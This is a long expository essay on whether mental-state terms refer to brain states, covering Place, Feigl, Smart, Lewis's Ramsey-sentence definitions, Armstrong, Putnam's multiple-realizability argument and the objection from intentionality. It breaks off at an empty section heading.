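# Do mental-state terms refer to brain states? The identity theory and the objection from intentionality

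## What it would mean for a mental term to refer to a brain state

The mind–brain identity theory holds that mental states and processes are states and processes of the brain. U. T. Place and Herbert Feigl gave the theory its modern form in the 1950s, and J. J. C. Smart took it up in 1959. Identity theorists claim that a headache is itself something happening in the brain, which is a stronger claim than one most people would grant, that something happens in the brain whenever somebody has a headache. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, an identity theorist need not add that the mind as a whole is the brain. People use "she has a good mind" and "she has a good brain" interchangeably, but nobody says that her mind weighs fifty ounces.

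The identity theory has to cover different kinds of mental terms, such as those in "Maria is in pain", "Maria sees the bus" and "Maria believes that the bus is late". A pain need not be directed at any object. Seeing takes an object, which normally has to be there. Believing takes a whole proposition, which may be false. An account that works for pain could therefore fail for belief.

All three terms apply to Maria, not to a part of her. When we ask whether "believes" refers to a brain state, we are asking what state Maria is in when the sentence is true of her, and whether that is a state of her brain. We are not asking whether her brain believes anything about buses.

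### Meaning, reference and translation

The reference, or denotation, of a term is the thing or kind of thing it picks out. Its meaning is, roughly, what a speaker has to grasp in order to use it. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, but they differ in meaning, since one describes a bright body seen before sunrise and the other a bright body seen after sunset. Somebody could use both expressions correctly without suspecting that they refer to the same planet, which people discovered through astronomy and could not have learned by reflecting on the words.

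In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart imagines a nation of late risers who have never seen Venus at dawn and have no expression for "the morning star". When they talk about the evening star, they are still talking about the morning star, though they cannot describe it as the planet seen at dawn. Lightning is a closer parallel to the mental case, because one of the two descriptions comes from a scientific theory. A flash of lightning is an electrical discharge, not something separate from it, and a peasant who knows nothing of electricity can still report the flash correctly.

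Identity theorists say that "pain" and some description of brain activity likewise differ in meaning but refer to the same thing. Smart suspects that resistance to this comes partly from what he calls a "Fido"–Fido theory of meaning, on which the meaning of an expression is the thing it names, as "Fido" names the dog Fido. That theory is false, because it implies that two terms with different meanings can never name one thing, and the two names for Venus do.

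A translation has to preserve meaning, so if "pain" and the brain description differ in meaning, neither can translate the other. Identity theorists readily concede this. Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), calls it "manifestly false" that statements about consciousness are statements about brain processes, and he gives three reasons. People can describe their sensations without knowing that they have brain processes. They check the two sorts of statement in entirely different ways. And there is no contradiction in supposing that a man has a pain while nothing is going on in his brain. These reasons show that the meanings differ, but not that the pain and the brain process are two different things.

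Place distinguishes two uses of the word "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" uses the "is" of definition and is true because of what its words mean. "His table is an old packing case" uses the "is" of composition. Nothing in the meaning of "table" has to do with packing cases, so one finds this out by looking, yet the table is the packing case and nothing else. Place thinks "consciousness is a process in the brain" also uses the "is" of composition.

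The identity theory is a claim about what exists, so it would be odd to test it by whether everyday mental terms can be translated into the terms of neuroscience. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the identity theory points out, nobody can translate sentences about trees into sentences about electrons and protons, and this gives nobody a reason to think that trees are anything other than complicated physical things.

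The claim that mental states are brain states is also stronger than the claim that the two are correlated. As Place notes, the tides vary with the stages of the moon, but a record of tidal levels is not a record of the moon's stages, because the moon and the sea are two causally connected things. Smart writes that one can correlate footprints with burglars, but not Bill Sikes the burglar with Bill Sikes the burglar. He means identity in the strict sense in which seven is the smallest prime number greater than five. So a brain scan that shows certain activity whenever a volunteer reports pain does not by itself establish that the pain is that activity, since we would expect the same result if the activity only caused the pain.

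### States, processes and events

Philosophers often use "brain state" and "brain process" interchangeably, which is harmless for many purposes. But the differences between states, processes and events matter for the question of which item in the brain a given mental term could refer to. A state is a condition that something is in, such as being asleep or being six feet tall. A process unfolds in stages, as digestion does. An event happens at a particular time, such as a window breaking or lightning striking.

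Pain seems to be a process, since it throbs, gets worse and wears off. Watching a bus go by is also a process, though catching sight of it is more like an event. Believing doesn't fit either description well. Maria can believe that the bus is late while she thinks about lunch, and she has believed that Paris is in France since childhood, even while asleep. Her beliefs don't require anything to be going on in her in the way a pain goes on. So if "believes" refers to anything in the brain, it more likely refers to something lasting, such as an arrangement of connections between nerve cells, than to a burst of activity.

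### Types and tokens

The telegram "love and love and love" contains two words if we count "love" and "and" once each, and five if we count every occurrence, as a telegraph clerk does when working out the charge. The standard way to describe this is to say that it contains two word types and five word tokens. The philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced these terms in 1906, using the example of "the", which occurs about twenty times on a printed page but is one English word.

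The type/token distinction also applies to mental states. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens* (2026), uses the sentence "Pain is common after surgery". This seems to be about a type, since a single pain happens to one patient on one occasion and so can't be common. "The pain woke him at four" is about a token.

"Pain is a brain state" can therefore mean two different things. Under type identity, pain as a kind is a kind of brain state, so all pains have a physical nature in common. Under token identity, each particular pain is a particular physical occurrence, but these occurrences may or may not have anything physical in common that other occurrences lack. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* credits Jerry Fodor with spelling out, in 1974, that type identity entails token identity but not the other way round. If pain is a kind of brain state, every instance of pain is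 an instance of that kind of brain state. But every instance of pain could be physical without pain being a physical kind. Every clock is a physical object, for example, but sundials, hourglasses and quartz watches do not form a kind that is useful in physics.

Tokens are easiest to understand when they are dated occurrences that one can count, such as the twinges Maria had this morning. It is much less clear what would count as one token of her belief that the bus is late, because a belief is a state, not an occurrence. Some philosophers deny that the type-token distinction applies to beliefs at all. Talk of "token beliefs" is common in the literature, but it assumes that a belief is a particular item that somebody could in principle locate.

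### Leibniz's law, and where it fails

Most of the arguments on both sides rely on Leibniz's law: if *a* is *b*, whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. In symbols, if *a* = *b*, then *Fa* if and only if *Fb*, for any property *F*.

Suppose that Maria's having a pain is a certain process in her brain, and that this process takes place between her ears. It follows that her having the pain takes place between her ears, even if it is her toe that hurts. Smart's theory committed him to this consequence, and he accepted it. It sounds strange, but that is no objection, because Maria cannot tell by introspection where her experiences take place.

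Opponents of the identity theory use the law to argue that mental states and brain states are distinct. They look for something that is true of the mental state but false of the brain state. This form of argument is valid. For example, if the burglar has large feet and the butler has small ones, the butler is not the burglar.

The pattern does not hold, however, inside "knows that" and "believes that". Suppose, to adapt a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the identity theory, that the professor of anatomy is also the dean of the medical school. A visitor who has sat through a lecture knows that the professor hiccups in lectures, but she does not know that the dean hiccups in lectures, because she does not know that the professor is the dean. If the law applied here, it would follow that the professor and the dean were two people, which they are not.

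Belief works the same way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, Ava sees Venus shining and believes that Hesperus is shining, "Hesperus" being an old name for Venus as the evening star. She does not believe that Phosphorus is shining, because she thinks "Phosphorus", the name for the morning star, refers to a different planet. In an influential 1892 explanation of such cases, Gottlob Frege distinguished a name's reference from its sense, which is the way the name presents its reference. Both names stand for Venus outside a that-clause, but inside one their senses matter, and these differ. Ava can therefore accept one thought and not the other without being irrational, though she is ignorant of some astronomy.

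Leibniz's law still holds, because it covers what is true of a thing however anyone describes it. The sentence "The visitor knows that the dean hiccups" does not simply report a property of the man, because its truth depends on the description "the dean" as well as on his habits. This is why the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy restricts the law to non-intensional properties.

The restriction rules out one natural argument against the identity theory. Aristotle thought the brain was an organ for cooling the body, so when he was in pain, he presumably knew that he was in pain without knowing that he was in a particular brain state. Concluding from this that his pain was not a brain state repeats the mistake about the professor and the dean.

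### Intentionality, and the objection from it

Intentionality is the property of being about something, or representing or standing for it. Maria's belief is about the bus, and its content is what it represents to be so, that the bus is late. People can think about things that are very distant, such as dinosaurs, or arguably nowhere, such as numbers. They can even think about things that do not exist. Nobody can kick a football that does not exist, but the explorer Ponce de León is supposed to have searched for the fountain of youth, which did not exist.

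Intentionality is easily confused with intending, in the everyday sense of meaning to do something. Intending is only one of the many states that have intentionality. Beliefs, hopes and fears have it too, and a person can hold a belief about the bus without meaning to do anything about it. Both words come from the Latin *tendere*, and the underlying picture is of a mind aimed at a target, like a bow.

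Intensionality, spelled with an *s*, is a property of sentences. A sentence is intensional if replacing one term in it with another term for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" is intensional because it can be true while "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" is false, even though both names refer to Venus. Intensional sentences also often don't imply that the things they mention exist. For example, "John believes that angels have wings" doesn't imply that there are any angels.

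Reports of belief are intensional and beliefs are intentional, but the two properties do not always occur together. Sentences about necessity can be intensional although they are not about anyone's mind. It is necessary that eight is greater than seven, and eight is the number of the planets, but it is not necessary that the number of the planets is greater than seven, since the solar system might have had fewer planets. And if seeing is a state directed at an object, some reports of intentional states are not intensional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intentionality gives the example of the French writer Romain Gary, who also published under the name Ajar. Anyone who saw Gary saw Ajar, whether or not she knew that they were one man.

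The objection to the identity theory is that beliefs, perceptions and desires are about things, but no material state is about anything, so no belief, perception or desire is a material state. The central premise, that no material state is about anything, comes from Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like intentionality.

This argument uses Leibniz's law against the identity theory, and it does not repeat the mistake about the professor and the dean. Aboutness is supposed to be a feature of the belief itself, whatever anyone knows about it and however they describe it. An identity theorist therefore cannot answer by repeating the example of the morning star and the evening star, and has to reject one of the premises. A parallel question arises about artificial intelligence. When somebody says that a language model believes that Paris is in France,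 could they be making a claim about the model's activation patterns, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for a given input?

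## The case that mental terms refer to brain states

Two terms that differ in meaning can refer to the same thing, but usually they don't, so an identity theorist needs a reason to think that "pain" and some description of brain activity are like "the morning star" and "the evening star" rather than "the moon" and "the tides". Place, Feigl and Smart mostly argued that identity makes the best sense of the correlations between experience and brain activity. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, David Lewis (1966) argued that the case was stronger than they had claimed, because anyone who believes that physics can explain physical events has to accept the identity theory.

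### Place on composition and the phenomenological fallacy

Place suspected his critics of assuming that two expressions with quite unconnected meanings cannot describe the same object. He answered with the example of a table that is an old packing case. He offered "consciousness is a process in the brain" as a scientific hypothesis of the same form, which evidence could support or overturn.

The table is an easy case because one look is enough to check both descriptions. Lancaster University's *The Identity Hypothesis* discusses a cloud, which people can see is a mass of suspended particles by moving closer to it. But Maria, like anyone else, will not find nerve cells by attending more closely to her pain. Lightning is a better parallel for pain, since people see the flash but know about the electric charges only through theory and experiment.

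Place offers a test to explain why the flash and the discharge are one event, while the moon and the tides are two things. The test is whether the scientific account explains the everyday observations. The electrical discharge produces the visual stimulation that leads an observer to report a flash. The moon acts on the sea, but it does not act in this direct way on the person who measures the tide. By this test, pain is a brain process if physiologists can explain people's introspective reports of pain by processes in their brains. The test is not decisive, because epiphenomenalists, who think that brain processes cause non-physical pains that have no effects of their own, would expect the same explanation of the reports.

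Introspective reports can also seem impossible to explain. Someone who stares at a bright red light and then looks at a white wall may report a green after-image, though nothing on the wall or in the brain is green. Place argued that concluding there must be something green in the mind commits what he called the phenomenological fallacy. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its entry on the identity theory, he describes this as the mistake of thinking that people who say how things look are describing what is on "a peculiar sort of internal cinema or television screen". He thinks that to report a green after-image is to report the sort of experience one normally has when looking at a green patch of light. A physiologist has to explain why the subject is having that sort of experience, and does not have to find anything green. Smart similarly says that the experience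 of having the after-image is a brain process, though the after-image itself is not.

Place's "is" of composition is hard to equate with identity, because identity is symmetrical and composition is not. If the morning star is the evening star, then the evening star is the morning star, but a wall consists of bricks while bricks do not consist of a wall. In a later survey, *Identity Theories*, Place admits that he was confused for a long time about whether his formulation and Smart's were equivalent. A heap of parts is not the thing they once formed, but he argues that the thing is identical to its parts in a specified arrangement.

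### Feigl on two terms with one referent

Feigl developed his version of the identity theory in Minnesota, independently of Place and Smart, and published it as *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* in 1958. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Feigl*, his version distinguishes evidence from reference. A father who sees his son grimace has evidence that the boy is in pain, but "pain" does not refer to the grimace. Similarly, a term from introspection and a term from neurophysiology can be applied on different evidence and still refer to the same thing. The boy knows his pain by acquaintance, because he has it, while a neurophysiologist knows it by description, as the process she identifies through theory and measurement.

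This gave Feigl another way to answer the complaint that the after-image is green and the brain is grey. He questioned the popular picture of matter, whereas Place had questioned that of experience. *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory* by Crawford explains that Feigl thought the grey, bumpy appearance of a brain is only evidence for what the brain is like. Physical theory describes the brain itself in abstract terms that don't specify how it would look to anybody. So a person who compares the green after-image with the grey tissue is comparing the subject's visual experience with the surgeon's.

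Feigl also held that the mental and physical terms both refer to "raw feels", the felt qualities of experience. Place and Smart instead started from the physical world and asked how experience fits into it. Crawford doubts that Feigl can coherently give priority to the mental. If a pain is identical with a brain process, it cannot be more mental than physical, just as Venus is not more the morning star than the evening star.

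Feigl, Place and Smart originally applied the theory to sensations and not to beliefs. Feigl thought the aboutness of belief was a matter for semantics, and that looking for it in the brain would be a category mistake. Place and Smart sympathised with the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who explained believing in terms of how a person is disposed to behave.

### Smart on what a sensation report says

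A common objection to the identity theory is that people who know nothing about the brain can still report their sensations. Smart's comparison with lightning answers this, because a person can report something without knowing its nature. But the answer leads to a harder objection. People identified the morning star by one property, its appearance at dawn, and the evening star by another. Similarly, if Maria can pick out her pain while knowing nothing about her brain, she must apparently pick it out by some property that is not neurological, most obviously how it feels. If that property is non-physical, the identity theorist must accept non-physical properties even after rejecting non-physical processes. Philosophers call this Black's objection, and Smart considered it the strongest he had to deal with.

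Smart replied that reports of sensation are topic-neutral, meaning that they leave open whether what they describe is physical. When a man says that he sees a yellowish-orange after-image, he means roughly that something is going on in him like what goes on when his eyes are open, he is awake, and there is an orange in good light in front of him. He mentions neither a brain process nor a non-physical quality. Smart compared him to a person who reports that somebody is in the room. If that somebody is a doctor, the report is about the doctor, not about a second person, even if the speaker does not know what a doctor is.

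This would also explain why people find it hard to say what their sensations are like in themselves. Smart thought that sensations have many properties, since brain processes do, but that we can report that two sensations are alike without knowing what those properties are. He was not sure this is possible, because it requires people to notice a likeness without being able to say what it consists in. It seems possible, since many people can hear that two voices are alike without being able to say how.

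Polger argues in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* that commentators who describe Smart as offering topic-neutral translations get him wrong. Smart needs the claim that ordinary talk of sensations is already neutral, and does not commit the speaker to anything non-physical. Being able to paraphrase that talk neutrally would not rule out non-physical qualities. If there were non-physical orange qualities, one could still refer to them neutrally, as whatever is typically present when one sees an orange.

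David Chalmers and David Rosenthal reject that claim, and Smart answers them in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the identity theory. Chalmers presents a dilemma about the words "something is going on". If they cover anything that goes on in a person, they do not capture what she is reporting. If they cover only experiences, the report is no longer neutral and does not help show that what she reports is a brain process. Smart replies that he means what *typically* goes on in the circumstances he describes. A person's heart beats when she sees an orange, but it beats at other times too, so the heartbeat is not what she is reporting.

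The reply deals with heartbeats, but it may not deal with the retina. Cells in the retina also respond in a characteristic way to light from an orange, and something similar may happen in them during an after-image. A person who reports an after-image is not reporting on her retina, and it is hard to see how Smart could exclude the retina without using the word "experience" or giving a neutral account of it. He suggests that a neutral account may be possible.

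Rosenthal objects that if we treat the properties of experiences as neither physical nor mental, we lose what is distinctively mental about them. Smart answers that a neutral description can still be true of something mental, much as arithmetic applies to things of any kind. He is right about what "neutral" means, but Rosenthal could reply that Maria reports how her pain feels, not only that it resembles what goes on in her on other occasions. Smart concedes that someone looking at the blue sky and green trees on a walk in a forest may find it hard to believe that the qualities of experience consist only in their likenesses and differences.

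### The argument from simplicity

Topic-neutrality shows at most that sensations could be brain processes. To argue that they are, Smart first has to show that sensation reports report something. Speaks (2006), in *Smart's defense of the identity theory*, sets out the alternatives Smart rejects. One is that a person who reports an after-image is describing how she is disposed to behave, but no stable pattern of behaviour goes with having an after-image. Another is that she is only expressing something, as if "I am in pain" were a sophisticated wince. Smart thinks she is making a genuine report, so she is reporting either a non-physical process or a physical one.

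Smart preferred the physical process because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more kinds of thing than we need. He expected science to explain everything else about human beings in physical terms, and found it unbelievable that sensations should be the one exception. Non-physical sensations would also need peculiar laws. The basic laws of physics relate simple things to each other, but these laws would have to relate a sensation to a configuration of perhaps billions of neurons. Feigl called such sensations "nomological danglers" because they would not fit into the network of scientific laws.

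Whether sensations are processes in the brain or in the heart is an empirical question, and Smart thinks the evidence overwhelmingly favours the brain. But he says no conceivable experiment could decide between the identity theory and epiphenomenalism. He compares the choice to one geologists faced in the nineteenth century, when the naturalist Philip Gosse proposed that the earth began about 4000 BC with its fossils and eroded cliffs already in place. No evidence could refute Gosse's hypothesis, but scientists reject it because it leaves millions of facts that nobody can explain, such as the shape of pterodactyl bones.

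Smart holds that simplicity decides the matter only if no good philosophical argument forces us to be dualists, so a sound version of Black's objection would defeat his argument from simplicity. Dualists can also try to make their laws less peculiar. Chalmers supposes that the felt qualities of experience consist of much simpler ingredients, and that the basic laws tie these ingredients to the basic entities of physics, not to whole brains.

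### Lewis's argument from causal roles

Lewis wanted an argument that did not rely on simplicity. He began with the example of a combination lock for a bicycle chain. All we need to know about being unlocked is that setting the combination typically causes it, and that a lock in this state typically opens when gently pulled. Suppose we then learn that the lock contains a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination typically lines up the slots, and the lock typically opens at a gentle pull when they are lined up. So in these locks, being unlocked is having the slots lined up, rather than a separate state that accompanies it.

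His argument about experience runs as follows:

1. What makes a state a certain kind of experience is its causal role, that is, its typical causes and effects.
2. Physical events never depend on anything non-physical for their explanation, and nothing non-physical has any effect on them.
3. The typical effects of experiences include behaviour, which is physical.
4. So nothing non-physical can fill the causal role of an experience, and experiences are physical states.
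5. States of the nervous system are the only physical states we know of that could fill these roles.
6. So experiences are states of the nervous system.

Lewis thinks the first premise is true because of what words for experiences mean. The premise leaves open whether neural states or "pulsations of ectoplasm" fill the roles, so it does not assume materialism. But it does rule out epiphenomenalism, because a state without effects would not be a pain. Behaviourists, who define experiences by behaviour alone, have trouble with a perfect actor who pretends all his life to be in pain, and with a lifelong paralytic who is in pain and cannot show it. Because the premise refers to typical effects, Lewis can allow that the paralytic is in the state that typically causes wincing, although it does not cause wincing in her.

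*Problems with Lewis' argument for the identity theory* (2012) objects that Lewis argues for a weaker version of the second premise and then uses a stronger one. Both versions do appear in his text. The success of physics gives us reason to think that we never *need* anything non-physical to explain a physical event, but the argument requires that nothing non-physical ever *causes* one. These claims differ because a cause can be unnecessary. For example, a second assassin's bullet can help to kill a man whom the first would have killed anyway. Lewis considers the view that a non-physical experience accompanies each brain state and redundantly causes the same behaviour. He replies that this would at best give us non-physical experiences alongside the physical ones. If so, there would still be physical pains, but Lewis would no longer have shown that all pains are physical.

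### Armstrong's extension to belief and desire

Lewis's 1966 argument is about experiences. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), D. M. Armstrong applied the same approach to mental states in general, including perception, belief, desire and emotion. Armstrong says that the concept of a mental state is primarily that of "a state of the person apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour", a definition that Lewis quotes as a statement of his own view in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). In some cases it is also the concept of a state that a certain sort of stimulus is apt to bring about. Armstrong first analyses each mental concept in this way and then argues, as a separate and contingent matter, that these states are states of the brain. Smart came to agree with him about beliefs and desires, but Place did not.

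In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smart illustrates belief and desire with a robot aeroplane that has to find its way from Melbourne to Sydney. Its designer would build in an electronic map of south-eastern Australia, which corresponds to belief, and an electronic equivalent of "go to Sydney", which corresponds to desire. If the wind blew the aeroplane off course, the map and the instruction would together bring it back.

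Beliefs are hard to define by their effects, because the behaviour a belief causes depends on what the person wants. Suppose Maria believes that the bus is late. She will start walking if she wants to get to work on time, but she will sit down and wait if she wants an excuse to miss a meeting. We therefore have to mention her desires to state the belief's role. But we also have to mention beliefs to state the role of a desire, so the definitions look circular.

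### A toy theory with three mental terms

Lewis removes the circle in his 1972 paper and explains his method with a detective story. A detective tells a group of people in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's business partner, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody has heard these names and the detective does not explain them, but his listeners understand that the names refer to whichever three people did these things. If they learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did them, and that no other three people did, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

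Lewis suggests that we think of mental terms as names that a theory introduced in this way. The theory consists of the platitudes that everybody knows about what causes mental states and what mental states cause. A full list would be enormous, but four sentences are enough to show the method:

- Damage to the skin typically causes pain.
- Pain typically causes wincing and worry.
- Pain and worry together typically cause a wish for help.
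- A wish for help typically causes calling out.

The three mental terms are "pain", "worry" and "wish for help". We can understand everything else, such as "skin", "wincing" and "causes", without the theory. If we join the four sentences into one and replace the mental terms by variables, we get a formula *T*[*x*, *y*, *z*] with no mental terms in it:

> Damage to the skin typically causes *x*; *x* typically causes wincing and *y*; *x* and *y* together typically cause *z*; and *z* typically causes calling out.

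If we now put "there are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that" in front of the formula, we get what philosophers call the theory's Ramsey sentence, after F. P. Ramsey. It tells us that some states fill the three places, but not which states they are. Lewis thinks that people who use the mental terms as names also imply that only one trio of states fills the places. This lets him define all three terms at once:

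> ⟨pain, worry, wish for help⟩ = the only trio ⟨*x*, *y*, *z*⟩ such that *T*[*x*, *y*, *z*]

Pain is the first member of this trio, worry is the second, and the wish for help is the third. Each state's role involves the others, but the definitions are not circular because no mental term appears on the right-hand side.

Suppose neuroscientists then discover three kinds of brain state, N₁, N₂ and N₃. Damage to the skin typically causes N₁, N₁ typically causes wincing and N₂, N₁ and N₂ together typically cause N₃, and N₃ typically causes calling out. No other trio of states does all this. The derivation is short:

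1. ⟨pain, worry, wish for help⟩ = the only trio such that *T*[*x*, *y*, *z*]. (definition)
2. ⟨N₁, N₂, N₃⟩ = the only trio such that *T*[*x*, *y*, *z*]. (discovery)
3. So ⟨pain, worry, wish for help⟩ = ⟨N₁, N₂, N₃⟩. (from 1 and 2, since both are identical with the same trio)
4. So pain = N₁, worry = N₂, and the wish for help = N₃.

The neuroscientists could make their discovery without using the word "pain". On Smart's account, scientists find that pain and N₁ occur together, and we then treat them as one thing because this is simpler. On Lewis's account, the identity follows from lines 1 and 2, so anyone who accepts both and still says that pain is distinct from N₁ contradicts herself.

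A dualist can reject either line. She may say that line 1 leaves out how pain feels, which brings back the dispute with Chalmers and Rosenthal. Or she may question the word "only" in line 2, since no experiment could rule out three non-physical states that accompany N₁, N₂ and N₃ and redundantly cause the same things. This possibility is a more serious problem for Lewis here than it was in 1966. He holds that if two trios of people fitted the detective's story, "X", "Y" and "Z" would not name anyone. By the same rule, if two trios of states fitted the theory, "pain" would not name anything. To exclude the non-physical trio, Lewis needs either the strong version of his claim about physics or an appeal to simplicity, so he has not made simplicity unnecessary.

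The platitudes don't all have to be true. If the detective said Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, his names would still refer to the culprits. Similarly, "pain" can still name the state that comes closest to filling its place, even though many pains cause no worry. The word would fail to name anything only if nothing came close, or if two candidates came equally close. Lewis also allows that different states may fill the places in different species, or even in different people.

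The definition is of "pain", and extending it to "is in pain" requires care. Lewis distinguishes an experience from the attribute of having it. If N₁ fills the role of pain, "pain" refers to N₁. But "Maria is in pain" means that she is in whatever state fills that role, which is different from saying that she is in N₁. Lewis compares this to the colour of his socks, which is blue. Saying that a car is the colour of his socks does not mean the same as saying that it is blue.

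### Polger's reassessment of Smart

Within about a decade of Smart's paper, most philosophers had given up the identity theory, mainly because they thought different physical states could realize the same mental state. Fifty years after the paper, Polger thinks they were too hasty. He finds eight theses in Smart and argues that an identity theorist today can keep nearly all of them. On this view, sensation reports are genuine reports, but they don't report anything irreducibly psychical. Sensations are strictly identical with brain processes, which is a claim about what exists, not about meaning, and is supported by considerations such as simplicity. An identity theorist can also accept that sensation reports are topic-neutral, but Polger thinks she only needs their meaning to be compatible with the identity.

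He gives up the thesis that every kind of thing has "logical" conditions, fixed by meaning, that something must satisfy to belong to it. Smart accepted this thesis, and Black's objection depends on it. Without it, there is no reason to suppose that Maria's word "pain" must have a defining property, whether physical or non-physical.

Polger can drop this thesis because of Saul Kripke's work from the early 1970s. Place, Feigl and Smart all called the identity of sensations and brain processes contingent, meaning that it could have been otherwise. They assumed that if it were necessary, people could know it just by thinking about it. Kripke argued that an identity can be necessary even if people cannot know it that way. People had to discover that water is H₂O, but if it is, water could not have been anything else. So if pain is a certain brain process, it is necessarily that process, even though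 we can learn this only through science.

Kripke also used this point against the identity theory. Smart discusses the objection that he can imagine turning to stone and still having aches and pains. He replied that he can also imagine that lightning is not an electrical discharge. But if identities are necessary, the mere possibility of a pain without the brain process would refute the theory. Kripke can explain why it seems possible that water is not H₂O, since we are imagining some other stuff that looks and tastes like water. He thinks we cannot explain the apparent possibility of pain without the brain process in this way, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Polger answers that an identity theorist denies that there could be a pain without the brain process, so asserting the possibility begs the question against her. That is a fair defence, though it does not explain why the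 possibility seems so real. Polger doubts that the identity theorist owes an explanation, and adds that he and others have offered some.

Polger's version of the theory has drawbacks. He accepts that if sensations are brain processes in every possible world, then dualism about sensations could not have been true. He also has to give up Lewis's derivation, which starts from the kind of definition he rejects. Without that definition, a discovery about what N₁ causes does not imply that N₁ is pain, and the identity theorist has to argue, as Place did, that identity is the best explanation of what we find.

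## Whether one term picks out one kind of brain state

Suppose neuroscientists establish that a brain state, N₁, fills the role of pain in humans. An octopus presumably feels pain too, but its nervous system is very different from ours, and N₁ may never occur in it. If so, pain as a kind is not N₁. Multiple realizability is the claim that different kinds of physical state can realize the same kind of mental state.

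### Putnam's argument from other species

Hilary Putnam first published the argument in 1967, in a paper that later appeared as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He agreed with identity theorists that "pain is a brain state" makes sense and could be true. He also thought that an identity would explain more than a correlation. Someone who says that light merely accompanies electromagnetic radiation still has to tell us what light is and why it accompanies the radiation, whereas someone who says that light is the radiation does not. Putnam's objection was that the identity theory is probably false, and he gave empirical reasons for this:

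1. If pain is a kind of brain state, there is some physical-chemical state that an organism's brain is in if and only if the organism is in pain.
2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in pain.
3. There is probably no physical-chemical state that the brains of all these animals are in when, and only when, they are in pain.
4. So pain is probably not a kind of brain state.

The first premise follows from what identity means, and it sets a demanding condition for the identity theory. The state must occur in any extraterrestrial that can feel pain, and it must be impossible in any creature that can't.

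Putnam offers little support for the second premise beyond remarking that octopuses "certainly feel pain". His argument needs the stronger claim that an octopus's pain is the same kind of mental state as Maria's. If the two were different kinds, their having different physical realizers would not count against the identity theory.

The third premise is a guess about biology, which Putnam admits could be wrong. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and from different kinds of cells, yet have almost the same physical structure. Evolution might likewise produce the same brain state for pain wherever pain evolves, but Putnam considers this an ambitious hypothesis.

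Putnam says the identity theory becomes more ambitious because identity theorists believe that every psychological state is a brain state. A single counterexample would then refute the theory, such as hunger having a different physical basis in mammals and octopuses, and Putnam thinks it overwhelmingly probable that we can find one. This argument works against Armstrong's version, but not against Place and Smart's original versions, since they could give up the identity for hunger and keep it for sensations such as pain.

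The argument is compatible with token identity. Each pain an octopus has may be a particular physical event in its nervous system, and each of Maria's pains may be one in hers. Token identity theorists, such as Donald Davidson, can therefore accept all four steps. But they still have to explain what makes both events pains, if not a shared physical property.

### Putnam's alternative

Putnam answers that the two animals share a functional organization. He describes an organism as a probabilistic automaton, a system with possible states and a table of rules. For each combination of a state and sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each next state and of each motor output. It does not specify what the states are made of, so a nervous system and an electronic circuit could both satisfy the same table.

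On this hypothesis, an organism can feel pain if it satisfies a table of the right kind. The table must include something like preferences and an ability to learn from experience, and the organism must have sensors that normally signal damage to its body. It is in pain when these sensors transmit their inputs, which rank very low among its preferences. Putnam adds that no organism capable of pain can be divided into parts that each satisfy such a table. He wants to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing that feels pain.

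He prefers this hypothesis mainly because we judge whether animals are hungry or thirsty by their behaviour. We would not call an animal thirsty unless it seemed to be trying to drink and stopped once it had drunk enough. So any two animals we call thirsty will be at least roughly alike in how their states lead to one another and to behaviour. Similar behaviour is much weaker evidence that their chemistry is similar.

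An identity theorist can reply that how we recognise something need not tell us what it is. We recognise lightning by its flash, but we don't conclude that everything with that kind of flash is lightning. Putnam would presumably answer that all lightning turned out to share a physical nature and that all thirst probably won't, which brings us back to the third premise.

Functionalism, as philosophers call views of this kind, does not imply that the mind is physical. Putnam points out that a body together with a soul could be a probabilistic automaton.

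### The role and the realizer

Glass and biscuits are both brittle, but the physical property that explains why glass breaks easily may not be the one that explains why biscuits do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the identity theory uses this example to distinguish two things that a word like "brittleness" could refer to. One is the state of having some property or other that explains why a thing breaks easily, which glass and biscuits share. The other, when we are talking about glass, is the particular physical property that explains why glass breaks easily.

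The same choice arises for "pain". The term could refer to the role state, which is the state of having some state that does the job of pain, or to the realizer, which is the state that does that job in a given creature. Similarly, an engineer can label a box in a circuit diagram "amplifier" without deciding whether a valve or a transistor will amplify the signal.

If "pain" refers to the role state, Maria and the octopus are in the same state, but that state is not N₁ or any other physical-chemical state. Maria is in the role state because she is in N₁, and the octopus is in it because it is in some other state. If "pain" refers to the realizer, Maria's pain is a brain state, but the octopus's pain is a different kind of state from hers.

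It is hard to see how the role state could cause behaviour. We want to say that Maria winced because of her pain. But if her pain is just the state of having something in her that typically causes wincing, then N₁, rather than her pain, seems to make her wince, just as the structure of the glass makes it break. The realizer can cause wincing without this difficulty, but if pain is the realizer, we need to explain what we mean when we say that Maria and the octopus are both in pain.

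Lewis solves this problem by distinguishing "pain", which refers to the realizer, from "is in pain", which means being in whatever state fills the role. Both animals can be in pain although their pains are different states. Much of the disagreement between functionalists and identity theorists is then about which of two states to call "pain". Smart, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks functionalists exaggerate how far they are from the identity theory, and mentions that Frank Jackson, Robert Pargetter and Elizabeth Prior see functionalism as a route to it. He finds the role reading more plausible for belief than for experience. When he reports a toothache, he seems to be concerned with the state itself, not with the fact that he has some state or other of a certain sort.

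### Identities for one species at a time

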